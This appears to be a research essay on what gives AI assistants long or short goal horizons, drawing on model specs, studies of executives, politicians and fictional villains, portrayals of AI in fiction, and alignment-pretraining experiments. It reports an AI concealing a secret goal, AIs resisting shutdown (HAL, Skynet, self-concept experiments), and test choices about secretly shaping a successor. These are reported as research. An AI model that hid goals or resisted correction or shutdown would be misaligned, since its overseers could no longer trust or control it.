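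OpenAI replaced this edition on 29 October 2026 with one based on five values. The new edition calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That benefit would outlast the conversation. OpenAI argues in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

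Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) contains the passage most relevant to the user's future. A user might later regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice fits their deeper commitments better. GPT can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will want as a decision the user has already made. The new edition also tells GPT to support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. Mowshowitz considers the new edition similar to the old one overall, in both philosophy and practice.

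OpenAI's rules put the model's own goals on the first step of the four-step scale, bounded by the request. The model may have to consider what will happen to the user years from now, as a doctor would, but only to give better help today. Its horizon is narrower than a doctor's, because a doctor may decide to check on a patient next spring without being asked.

Claude, Anthropic's model, is harder to classify. Anthropic says Claude's constitution describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Unlike a rule, which can state when a task is over, a virtue such as kindness has no obvious stopping point. How far ahead a character described by its virtues looks may therefore depend more on the people it resembles. Marks and colleagues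 describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant. They note that some traits developers may want, such as comfort with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, are uncommon in fiction, and recommend adding characters with those traits to the training text.

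## Founders, politicians, conquerors and other people with lasting aims

Clerks and assistants mostly work on what someone else has asked for, while founders, politicians and conquerors choose their own aims, which writers often describe in detail. There is evidence that these three belong on different steps of the scale, though people tend to group them together as ambitious. Some of the people who look furthest ahead, such as monks and conservationists, are not ambitious in the usual sense.

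### Founders and chief executives

Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2022), in *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, used language-processing software to find the goals in the annual letters that heads of the 150 largest US companies wrote to shareholders from 1955 to 2020. In 1955, 60% of the letters contained an explicit goal. By 2020 almost all did, and the average number of goals had risen from two to almost ten. By the mid-1990s, virtually every company gave higher profits as a goal. Broader goals such as protecting the environment spread from 20% of companies in the 1980s to 90% in 2020.

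Most of these goals have no natural end, since a company that raises its profits this year will want to raise them again next year. The company in such a letter is a character with an open-ended goal, but the executive who signs it may not share that goal. Rajan and colleagues found that about 96% of top executives' variable pay depended on share prices and other financial results. Share prices partly reflect what investors expect years from now, so this pay doesn't necessarily encourage short-term thinking, but an executive can sell the shares and leave. Some of the goals also look like public relations. Companies fined by the Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, were more likely to announce environmental goals afterwards.

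Other researchers have tried to measure executives' horizons from their language. Lyandres, in *Managerial horizon*, classified millions of passages from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, as about performance, strategy or activity, and rated managers as more short-term the more they emphasised performance. Companies with more short-term managers spent less on research and equipment, and their earnings grew more slowly. Kabanoff and Keegan, in *Strategic Short-termism as an Issue of Top-Teams' Temporal Orientation*, counted references to time in texts from 1,653 listed Australian companies between 1992 and 2005, and their results went against the common complaint that companies neglect the long term. Neither measure can show whether managers care what happens to the company after they leave. The second step of the scale, goals bounded by a role, seems a reasonable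 default for a hired chief executive.

Founders have a reputation for looking further ahead. *Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) quotes the investor Ben Horowitz, who prefers to fund companies that their founders will run, partly because founders care about "building a company that lasts". His firm competes to invest in founders' companies, so he also has an interest in praising founders. Fitzgerald mentions less encouraging examples too, including Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed.

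The investment figures give Horowitz some support. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that large US companies still run by their founders spent more on research and equipment than other large US companies. This doesn't prove that founders cause the extra spending, because a founder may stay on when the company's prospects are good. To address this, Fahlenbrach predicted whether a founder would still be in charge from early facts about the company, such as whether it had a founder's name when it first sold shares to the public. Higher spending could also mean that founders waste money because nobody can remove them, but the stock market did not react badly when founders announced mergers.

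Spending on research is a sign of patience, but a founder who plans to sell in seven years also has good reason to invest in it for the first five. Most founders probably belong on the third step, where aims are bounded by a life or project, and those who want their grandchildren to run the company belong on the fourth.

### Politicians

Economists have long suspected that elected politicians plan only as far as the next election. According to *Politics and Public Investment*, William Nordhaus argued in 1975 that governments have an incentive to stimulate the economy just before a vote because voters like the temporary fall in unemployment. If this incentive alone drove politicians, their horizons would shrink as the election approached.

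Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested this on more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada. They asked each to imagine a busy bridge in very poor repair. The choice was between a quick patch that would last ten years and a new bridge that would last at least 60 years but take five years to build, with heavy traffic in the meantime. The new bridge would always open after the next election, so politicians who chose it would face annoyed voters before they got any credit.

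A majority of the politicians chose the new bridge in each of the three years of the survey. Support fell by about 12 percentage points when the researchers changed the question to emphasise detours and frustrated residents. The time until the next election made no measurable difference, but politicians who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the long term. Politicians may be adopting the horizon they expect of voters, or those who look ahead may assume that voters do too.

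This was an imaginary vote on one kind of project, and Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may worry about elections less than most politicians do. Evidence from real budgets is mixed. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length*, studied US states that lengthened their governors' terms from two years to four. The longer terms reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, mainly where the governor expected a close race. But *Term Limits* (2008) found no significant difference in spending or deficits between leaders with and without term limits in 52 countries from 1977 to 2000.

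A political party can outlast all its current members, so it may look further ahead than they do. According to *The Politics of Technological Progress* (2016), parties with weak institutions have short horizons and are more likely to boost the economy in election years. In *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments*, Jacques found that parties with a better chance of entering office devote more of their manifestos to long-term investments such as education and infrastructure. Politicians write these texts about their own plans, so in a corpus that includes manifestos, likely winners may seem more far-sighted than likely losers.

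The second step roughly fits most politicians. Someone who votes for a 60-year bridge may care about the town for decades, or may only think the bridge will please voters. No politician in these studies was asked what they want for themselves, so we can't learn from the studies how many hope for a place in history.

### Conquerors and dynasts

Conquerors and founders of dynasties are the clearest examples of the fourth step, at least as their biographers describe them. In Plutarch's life of Pyrrhus, a Greek king who went to war with Rome, his adviser Cineas asks what he will do after beating the Romans. Pyrrhus says he will take Sicily, then Carthage, then Macedonia and Greece. When Cineas asks what comes after that, Pyrrhus says they will relax, drink and talk. Cineas points out that they could already do that. Pyrrhus's plan has an end, but in Plutarch's telling he always finds another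 country to conquer before he reaches it.

China's First Emperor had a more explicit open-ended goal. According to the historian Sima Qian, he announced after unifying the country in 221 BC that his successors would be called the Second Emperor, the Third Emperor and so on for ten thousand generations, but his dynasty fell within four years of his death.

Plutarch wrote more than three centuries after Pyrrhus died, and the conversation he reports between Pyrrhus and Cineas is suspiciously neat. Sima Qian served the dynasty that replaced the First Emperor's and may have wanted the emperor's ambition to look foolish. Both writers also knew how their subjects' lives had turned out.

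Rulers' own writing varies more in how much it shows of their long-term aims. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, was plainly writing for posterity, since he left an account of his achievements to go on bronze tablets outside his tomb. Julius Caesar had large ambitions too, but much of his account of his wars in Gaul is about grain, river crossings and the next battle. A model trained only on that account would learn more about his logistics than about his ambitions.

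A model trained on many biographies probably learns to associate a conqueror's traits with one another. This may be why fine-tuning a model on harmless details of a historical tyrant's life can also make it express the tyrant's views. If open-ended ambition is one of the associated traits, such fine-tuning could elicit it too.

### People who look far ahead for others

A list of ambitious people leaves out many of those with the longest horizons, such as parents, who want their children to do well even after they themselves have died. But parents' posts on web forums are often about immediate problems, such as a child's fever, so a corpus can contain a lot of their writing and few statements of their long-term goals.

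Scientists sometimes start projects they know they will not live to finish. In 1879 William Beal, a botanist in Michigan, buried 20 bottles of seeds to find out how long seeds can survive in soil. His successors still dig up a bottle at intervals, and the last is due in 2100. The experiment will have taken 221 years, but it belongs on the third step, like building a cathedral.

A monastery usually has no planned end. The monks of Monte Cassino in Italy, which Saint Benedict founded in the sixth century, have rebuilt their abbey several times, most recently after Allied bombers destroyed it in 1944. A monk promises obedience and spends much of the day praying at fixed hours and doing work the abbot assigns. So a monk can serve an open-ended purpose through small tasks that other people choose, without wanting power. But religious orders are not always harmless. The Teutonic Knights, who took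 monastic vows, conquered Prussia in the thirteenth century and ruled it for generations.

Conservationists can also have open-ended goals. Since 1907 Britain's National Trust has been able to declare its land inalienable, which prevents the Trust from selling it. But to protect land permanently, the Trust first had to acquire it, and it is now one of the largest landowners in the country. Someone who wants a wood to stand forever has good reasons to seek money, land and legal authority, just as someone who wants a lasting empire does. The conservationist is less dangerous mainly because of the goal itself and the methods that seem acceptable, and the length of the horizon makes little difference.

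### Villains in Victorian novels

Fiction may teach a model that people who want power are bad. The best evidence comes from *Hierarchy in the Library* (2008), in which John Johnson, Joseph Carroll, Jonathan Gottschall and Daniel Kruger studied British novels from the long nineteenth century. They put a questionnaire online, mainly for scholars and students of Victorian literature. According to *Graphing Jane Austen* (Carroll, Gottschall and colleagues, 2012), the website listed about 2,000 characters from some 200 novels, and about 519 people filled in 1,470 questionnaires on 435 characters from 144 of the novels.

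Respondents said whether a character was a protagonist, an antagonist or a minor figure. They then rated the character's personality, their own emotional response to the character, and how important each of 12 motives was to the character. The researchers reduced the 12 motives to five factors using factor analysis, which groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together.

| Factor | Main motives | Who scored high |
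|---|---|---|
| Social dominance | Wealth, power and prestige, with little interest in helping people outside the family | Antagonists of both sexes |
| Constructive effort | Education and culture; building, creating or discovering something; making friends; helping people outside the family | Protagonists, especially men |
| Romance | Finding a lover or a spouse | Female protagonists |
| Subsistence | Survival and routine work for a living | Male protagonists |
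| Nurture | Caring for children and other relatives | Female protagonists |

Of the five factors, antagonists stood out only on social dominance. The researchers concluded that the desire for dominance is almost their only motive. Their personalities fitted this motive, and readers strongly disliked them. Protagonists had a wider range of motives. A later article by the same team, also called *Graphing Jane Austen* (2012), describes protagonists and their friends as cooperative communities that antagonists threaten.

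The team explained the pattern by evolution. They proposed that hunter-gatherers kept would-be tyrants in check, and that novels let readers take part in something similar. The title of The Little Professor's blog post on the study, *Perhaps I am not sufficiently evolved*, is clearly sceptical. But the ratings could be accurate even if the theory is wrong.

A more serious problem is that the same person assigned a character's role and rated the character's motives. A reader who remembers someone as the villain may exaggerate how much that character wanted power. Respondents also chose which characters to rate, so the sample probably favours memorable ones. The two groups differed so sharply that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they could make it look larger than it is.

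If a model learns from novels like these, it may come to associate wanting power with being a villain. How strongly it does so depends on the share of power-seeking characters who are antagonists. This is easy to confuse with the study's main finding, which is that most antagonists want power. Suppose a set of novels has 60 antagonists, 50 of whom want power, and 300 other characters, 30 of whom want it. Then 83% of the antagonists want power, and antagonists make up 63% of the characters who want it. If 60 of the other characters wanted power instead of 30, the second figure would fall to 45%, while the first would stay the same.

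The study also rated characters' motives, not their goal horizons. In *Did Dracula and Emily Brönte help us evolve?* in Maclean's, one of the researchers used Count Dracula as an example of a dominant antagonist. Dracula has lived for centuries and intends to go on living, so his goal is open-ended. George Wickham, in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, mainly wants to marry an heiress and get out of debt. Both could score high on social dominance, though Wickham plans little beyond the marriage.

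Heroes can have lasting aims too. Tertius Lydgate, the young doctor in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, wants to reform medicine and make a great discovery, and discovery counts towards constructive effort. So these novels may teach that a character who wants lasting power is probably bad, while one who wants to create something lasting may well be good. They don't obviously teach the broader lesson that looking far ahead is wicked.

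### Ambition in newer stories

Research on more recent fiction separates ambition from wickedness more clearly. In *Archetypometrics, a Pragmateia*, Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues analysed ratings of 2,000 characters from 341 films, television series and books. The ratings covered 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as lazy and diligent. The researchers used singular value decomposition to find the few combinations of these traits on which the characters differ most.

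The first direction runs from "Fool" to "Hero" and the second from "Angel" to "Demon". *Ousiometrics* (2021), which uses the same kind of data, lists the traits that matter most on each. Driven and persistent characters are closer to Hero than unambitious ones and quitters. Arrogant, competitive and selfish characters are closer to Demon than humble, cooperative and altruistic ones. In these stories, then, being driven is linked mainly to being capable, and being selfish is linked to being dangerous.

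Singular value decomposition always produces directions at right angles, so the right angle between these two isn't evidence that ambition and villainy are unrelated. The positions of the traits are more useful evidence. The researchers found that the pair "villainous" and "heroic" runs diagonally, so that a heroic character is both powerful and safe. On this map, being driven makes a character slightly more heroic if nothing else changes. The researchers also place the "Dominator" type halfway between the Demon and the Hero. That fits the Victorian result fairly well, because a character who wants power over others is likely to be both driven and selfish.

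Research by the communication scholar Matthew Grizzard, described in Gambini (2017), suggests that audiences see villains as competent as well as immoral. Modern stories also have protagonists who want power. John Dutton, the main character of the television series *Yellowstone*, has the highest masculinity rating in *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026), which draws on the same collection of characters. Dutton is a rancher who will do almost anything to keep his land in the family, which makes him a dynast.

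A trait such as "driven" doesn't specify what a character wants or when the character would stop. *Character is Destiny* (2024) comes closer to describing goals, using GPT-4 to sort the motives behind fictional characters' decisions into categories such as "Desires and Goals" and "Power and Control". But a decision to seize a throne would get the same label whether the character wanted to rule for a week or to found a dynasty.

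The largest study of stories in actual training text has a similar gap. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) trains two small classifiers to score passages on features such as conflict, emotion and sense of place, and applies them to about 13 million passages from Dolma. One score, from 1 to 5, measures how central a character's thoughts, reasoning and motives are, but not what the character is aiming for. The passages are only three sentences long, and the study's definition of an event excludes anything that hasn't happened yet. A passage about a woman planting an oak for her great-grandchildren could therefore get the same scores as one about a woman planting lettuce for Sunday lunch.

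## AIs in fiction and in writing about AI

Fictional AIs may influence the Assistant more than human villains do, because developers tell the model that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues say this is one of the first things a model learns in post-training, and they expect the Assistant to draw on the AIs in its pretraining text from then on.

An invented example shows how much that label can matter. Suppose that a corpus has 100 AI characters and 9,900 human ones, and that 40 of the AIs and 500 of the humans have open-ended goals. A character picked at random has an open-ended goal 5.4% of the time, but an AI picked at random has one 40% of the time. If someone adds 100 AIs with modest goals, the overall share falls only to 5.3%, while the share among AIs halves to 20%. Real models probably combine the label with other clues. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant also resembles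 human interpreters and reviewers, so AIs in text are only one of its sources.

Some of those AIs have very short horizons. Amazon's Alexa finishes its task once it sets a timer, and a shopkeeper in a video game sells the player a sword and then waits for the next customer. Marks and colleagues report that patterns of internal activity associated with chatbots such as Alexa, and with computer-controlled characters in video games, often appear when a model talks to a user.

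At the other extreme, Claude Opus 4 named a paperclip goal. Researchers had asked what made it different from other AI assistants and had written the start of its private reasoning themselves, with words about a secret goal. The model named the goal, planned to keep the conversation on the user's needs so that nobody would notice, and then gave an ordinary, polite answer.

Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal. They think the model drew on writing about AI takeover to produce a plausible secret goal for an AI. Since the researchers supplied the idea of a secret, the reply isn't evidence that Claude had one. It does show that the model readily produced an open-ended goal when it had to invent a secret for an AI. The researchers also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world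 to make paperclips, but don't say how often.

### Fictional AIs by horizon

The ship's computer in *Star Trek* mostly answers the crew's questions and then waits. Like a footman in a novel, it has few lines, and the audience seldom learns whether it wants anything.

A request-bounded goal can also last almost forever. In Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956), two technicians ask a computer, to settle a five-dollar bet, whether entropy, the universe's tendency to run down, can be reversed. The computer doesn't have enough data. Its successors keep working on the question for ten trillion years, until the last computer finds the answer after the stars have gone out. The robot in the film *WALL-E* (2008) has spent centuries compacting rubbish on an abandoned Earth, a job that would end if the planet were ever clean.

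HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a mission to complete, which puts it on the third step of the scale. When the astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL starts killing them, partly because it can't complete the mission if it is switched off. Self-protection is therefore weak evidence of an open-ended goal. Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, has a more clearly open-ended goal. It turns on humanity to survive after its operators try to shut it down, and survival has no end point.

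Some of the AIs with the longest horizons mean well. Asimov's robot Daneel Olivaw secretly guides humanity for thousands of years. The computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) promises an end to war and famine, but under its own permanent rule. A model could learn from these stories that powerful AIs plan far ahead without learning that they are wicked.

### Counts of fictional AIs

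Nobody seems to have counted how many fictional AIs belong on each step. The largest related dataset comes from *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and Princeton University. The study used a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall each decision and invent alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books.

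The study's best-known figure is that AIs' decisions in science fiction agree with human values only 21.2% of the time. It comes from 51 questions drawn from six works, one of which is Nick Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*. The others include *The Terminator*, *2001* and *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play about a robot uprising. Three people judged the answers, and the researchers used only those on which all three agreed. The figure therefore describes a few famous works, most of them about disasters, and can't be applied to science fiction in general.

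A broader part of the study covers 13,058 decisions from 783 works. A language model labelled why the bad decisions were made. The most common reasons were misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, and strategic advantage for 0.3%. By this count, fictional AIs go wrong much more often by carrying out a task badly than by protecting themselves. But the labels don't record how long a goal lasts, and an AI that misinterprets an order for paperclips may still pursue that goal indefinitely.

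All of this comes from a language model's memory, which is not always accurate. In the question about Skynet, for example, the AI wants to launch nuclear weapons to protect the planet, but in the film, as Sermanet and colleagues point out, it sees humans as a threat to itself. Relying on the model's memory is a defect in a study of fiction, but it is useful for studying models, because a model's idea of Skynet depends on what it has retained from the text.

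A model trained on these stories doesn't necessarily rate the behavior in them as desirable. When asked whether each answer was desirable, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, agreed with the human judges 79.4% of the time. A model may still predict that an AI in HAL's position would do what HAL did.

Counts of films are less detailed. Peiro, Loup and Aroles found 113 films dealing with AI in the Internet Movie Database. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* estimates a roughly 50% chance that an AI in mainstream entertainment will try to annihilate humanity. A researcher who examined more than 50 films for a book writes in *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (The Conversation) that fear of AI has stayed remarkably consistent over the decades. None of these findings establishes the AIs' goal horizons. Even annihilating humanity is a goal that can be completed, and the films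 differ in what the AI wants afterwards.

### Changing the AIs in the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested directly whether the AIs in pretraining text affect how a model behaves as an AI. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion more tokens in "midtraining", a final stage of pretraining with longer and higher-quality documents.

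The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the second, they removed documents that contained certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative word such as "kills". They trained the other two on the unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added. One model's synthetic documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

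The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, but probably a much smaller share contains AI characters. The researchers accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. The filter caught, for example, a news report about military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. The researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of others, so the filtered model was trained on just as much text.

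To test the models, the researchers used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. Each question states that the model is an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow their developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles, essays and podcasts. The researchers wrote no synthetic documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether the effects would generalise.

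The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. It includes four more models that were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens after midtraining. The post-trained figures are for models given no instruction about what kind of assistant to be.

| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
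|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Good examples at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

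Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered base model's 45% is close to no preference. The increase to 51% with bad examples throughout is small, and it didn't appear on the textbook questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. Adding them worked better than removing text about AI. One reason may be that the filtered model had read almost nothing about how an AI behaves when the stakes are high, while many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it.

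Post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. When the post-trained models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered one still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples throughout.

After post-training, the model that read bad examples throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one, which is hard to explain if the only effect of more text about bad AIs is to give them more prior weight. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that learned early what it looks like. In terms of Bayes' rule, a bad character loses more weight with each good reply if the model can clearly tell it apart from a good one. But the models that read bad examples only late should also have learned the distinction, and they ended up worse than the unfiltered model.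 The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The researchers also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and new stories about a virtuous character. Both had much less effect than the documents that directly described high-stakes decisions. Novels are mostly scenery, plot and other characters, and Huck's AI companion doesn't face decisions such as whether to copy itself to another server. The successful documents were also much more similar to the test questions, so the results don't show that fiction in general has little influence.

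These results are only indirect evidence about horizons, because the questions test for self-preservation, power-seeking, deception and similar risks. An AI that makes its successor loyal to its own values must care about what happens after it is replaced. But in another question, a hospital AI can falsely present a treatment as within its authority, and it might do so only to help today's patient. The drop from 45% to 9% could therefore mean that the AIs have shorter horizons, or that they are equally far-sighted but more honest or more willing to accept human control. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning with a reward signal, so the study doesn't show whether the effect of the good examples would last through such training.

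### One name across many conversations

Text about AI can also suggest a long horizon without describing any lasting ambition. Writers usually refer to an AI by its model name, as in "Claude fixed the bug" or "ChatGPT passed the exam", as though one being took part in every conversation. If the Assistant thinks of itself that way, its self continues after a conversation ends. A wish to do well for itself could then extend over the model's years in service, or further if the self includes later models with the same name.

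*The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, compares AIs to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system. Either a single trunk or the whole grove can be seen as a tree. Similarly, an individual AI can be seen as the one in a single conversation or as the one made up of all conversations with the same trained model. The essay also discusses Tibetan lamas whose communities recognise them in childhood as reincarnations. Such a child hears stories about his previous life, and people greet him as an old friend. A new model that has read about its predecessors and shares their name is in a somewhat similar position.

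Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what happens when a model adopts a particular idea of itself. They fine-tuned five open models on each of five ideas of what "I" means, using 1,200 short dialogues per idea, which gave 25 new versions. The dialogues explained what the self was and when it would end, but expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then gave the models multiple-choice scenarios.

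| What "I" means (figures in %) | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by that copy | Makes its successor a continuation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no added idea | under 1 | 47 | 4 |
| This running process | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| The model's weights | 70 | 74 | 11 |
| The model family | 39 | 74 | 48 |
| The model's goal | 80 | 95 | 44 |
| The model's preferences | 83 | 84 | 43 |

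The last column is the most relevant to horizons. In that scenario, the operator has the model build a more capable successor and then retire. The original models almost always chose a successor that would follow the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation of themselves almost half the time, even though they would not be around to see the result. Models that identified with their weights rarely did, presumably because a successor would have different weights.

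A narrow self also carried risks. Models that identified with the running process rejected a proposal to end that process 52 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that identified with their family became more willing to accept changes to everything except the family. So an AI with a wide self may be easier to switch off but care more about what succeeds it.

Every result comes from a hypothetical choice in a single exchange, and no model could copy itself or build anything. The original models' answers are also evidence against the idea that ordinary text already gives models a very wide self. These models were presumably trained on many sentences about AIs under their model names, but they accepted an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of their answers. They did slightly favor their own copies, approving 15% of proposals to duplicate themselves and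 none to duplicate an unrelated system. Hao and Ho show what could happen if a model identified with its family, but we don't know how often models come to do so without such training.

A model's conversations could also have a lasting combined effect even if it has no long-term goal in any of them. *The Pando Problem* gives the example of European colonists, who often had no common plan but transformed whole continents because they shared assumptions and incentives, and copies of one model have far more in common than the colonists did.

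### Real assistants and purpose-made characters

Since chatbots became popular, training text has increasingly included the words of real assistants, such as the chat transcripts in the K2 Team's corpus. Marks and colleagues think that if developers left an assistant's displays of emotion alone in post-training, the assistant would probably mimic displays common in pretraining text, especially those of earlier assistants.

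Most of these transcripts probably show request-bounded work, such as correcting an essay or writing a function. If so, they make open-ended goals rarer among AIs without changing much else, as the 100 modest AIs did in the invented corpus. News and research about real assistants may have the opposite effect, because people write about assistants that scheme against their developers rather than ones that correct essays. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

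Developers can also write the characters they want. Marks and colleagues mention that Anthropic has trained models on descriptions of AIs behaving admirably, in a separate phase after pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* goes further by making one character comment on ordinary documents throughout pretraining. The researchers took 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total, split evenly by volume between harmful and harmless text. At a random point in each, they inserted a short first-person reflection on the text so far, guided by a written constitution. A special marker before each reflection showed that the assistant was speaking. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training text.

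The models all had three billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, and received the same post-training. On moral dilemmas unlike those in training, models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than ordinary models. Models trained on the same reflections only at the end of pretraining showed no such improvement. The models that had the reflections from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

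Tice and colleagues had found that adding good examples only at the very end worked almost as well as including them throughout. The two studies may disagree because they used different documents and tests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the advantage of starting early also grew with scale, from about 4 points for a smaller model with less training to 19 for the larger one, so small experiments may not show it.

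The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only if the post-training examples matched the character in the reflections. The model has to learn that the assistant in a chat is the same character, a step the researchers call "persona binding". When they left out all post-training examples that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early models still cited it 21% as often as usual, on average. Ordinary models never cited the article because they had never seen it. Further training on chemistry weakened the values of all the models, although the early ones stayed ahead. The researchers have not yet tested whether the character persists after reinforcement learning.

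*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites other 2026 studies that teach models the reasons behind desired behaviour, or insert safety judgments between passages of text. These methods could in principle give an AI character a chosen goal horizon, for example by describing an assistant that plans a ten-year project carefully and is content to hand it over. The character in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has no specified horizon. It comments on millions of documents without being asked, so its values don't depend on a request, but we can't infer from its commitment to truthfulness whether it wants anything to happen after the conversation ends.

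## How models reproduce a character's sense of time

When a model switches from playing a librarian to playing a conqueror, its vocabulary and manners change. It is harder to tell whether its choices also give more weight to the distant future. Researchers don't seem to have measured this directly, but they have measured how long a delay a model will accept for a larger reward, and whether that depends on the character it plays.

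### Choosing between sooner and later

Economists measure patience by offering people a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Over many such choices, most people's answers roughly fit a hyperbola:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the later sum, $D$ is the delay in days, and $V$ is what the later sum is worth to the person today. The discount rate $k$ is higher for less patient people. At $k = 0.013$ per day, which is typical of adults who don't use drugs, $100 due in 100 days is worth $100/2.3$, or about $43 today. At $k = 0.004$ it is worth $100/1.4$, or about $71. A person with the higher rate would therefore take $50 now instead of waiting for the $100, while a person with the lower rate would wait.

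Hyperbolic discounting reduces value steeply at first and then more slowly, whereas the constant discount factor of reinforcement learning reduces it by the same proportion at every step. At $k = 0.013$ per day, $100 is worth about $43 if it is due in 100 days and about 42 cents if it is due in 50 years. A constant daily discount that also gives $43 at 100 days leaves practically nothing after 50 years.

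Language models have given mixed results on such questions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbola, and the fit was better for larger models. But *LLM economicus?* (2024), which used delays of up to 50 years, describes the models it tested as much more irrational than rational about time.

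### Characters who wait and characters who don't

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing a model's character changes its choices between earlier and later payments. The researchers gave 12 models from six companies lists of eight questions about tiny sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first question at which it would choose the later payment. The researchers used that number to calculate a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, where a higher figure means more patience.

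The researchers compared 12 instructions. Eight gave the model an identity: a human being, an AI agent or assistant, a man, a woman, a finance minister, or a human living in Iran, the USA or Europe. One put it in a national disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future. Two told it to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and one told it to think step by step.

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, followed the instructions about time orientation. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, and the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question were scattered.

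The two reasoning models also responded to some of the characters, preferring later payments as finance ministers and sooner ones as disaster victims. Both were future-oriented when told to act as an AI. None of the 12 models changed its choices based on where the character lived.

The finance minister is better evidence about character than the disaster victim. Almost anyone in the disaster victim's situation would take the money now, whereas the minister's instruction names a job and doesn't mention time. The models must have drawn the minister's patience from what they had learned about ministers. The AI's patience is harder to interpret. It could come from far-sighted AIs in fiction, or simply from an AI having no bills to pay.

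Character made a much larger difference in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026). The paper adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each of about 20 simulated minutes, an agent either ate the marshmallow for one point or kept waiting to earn two.

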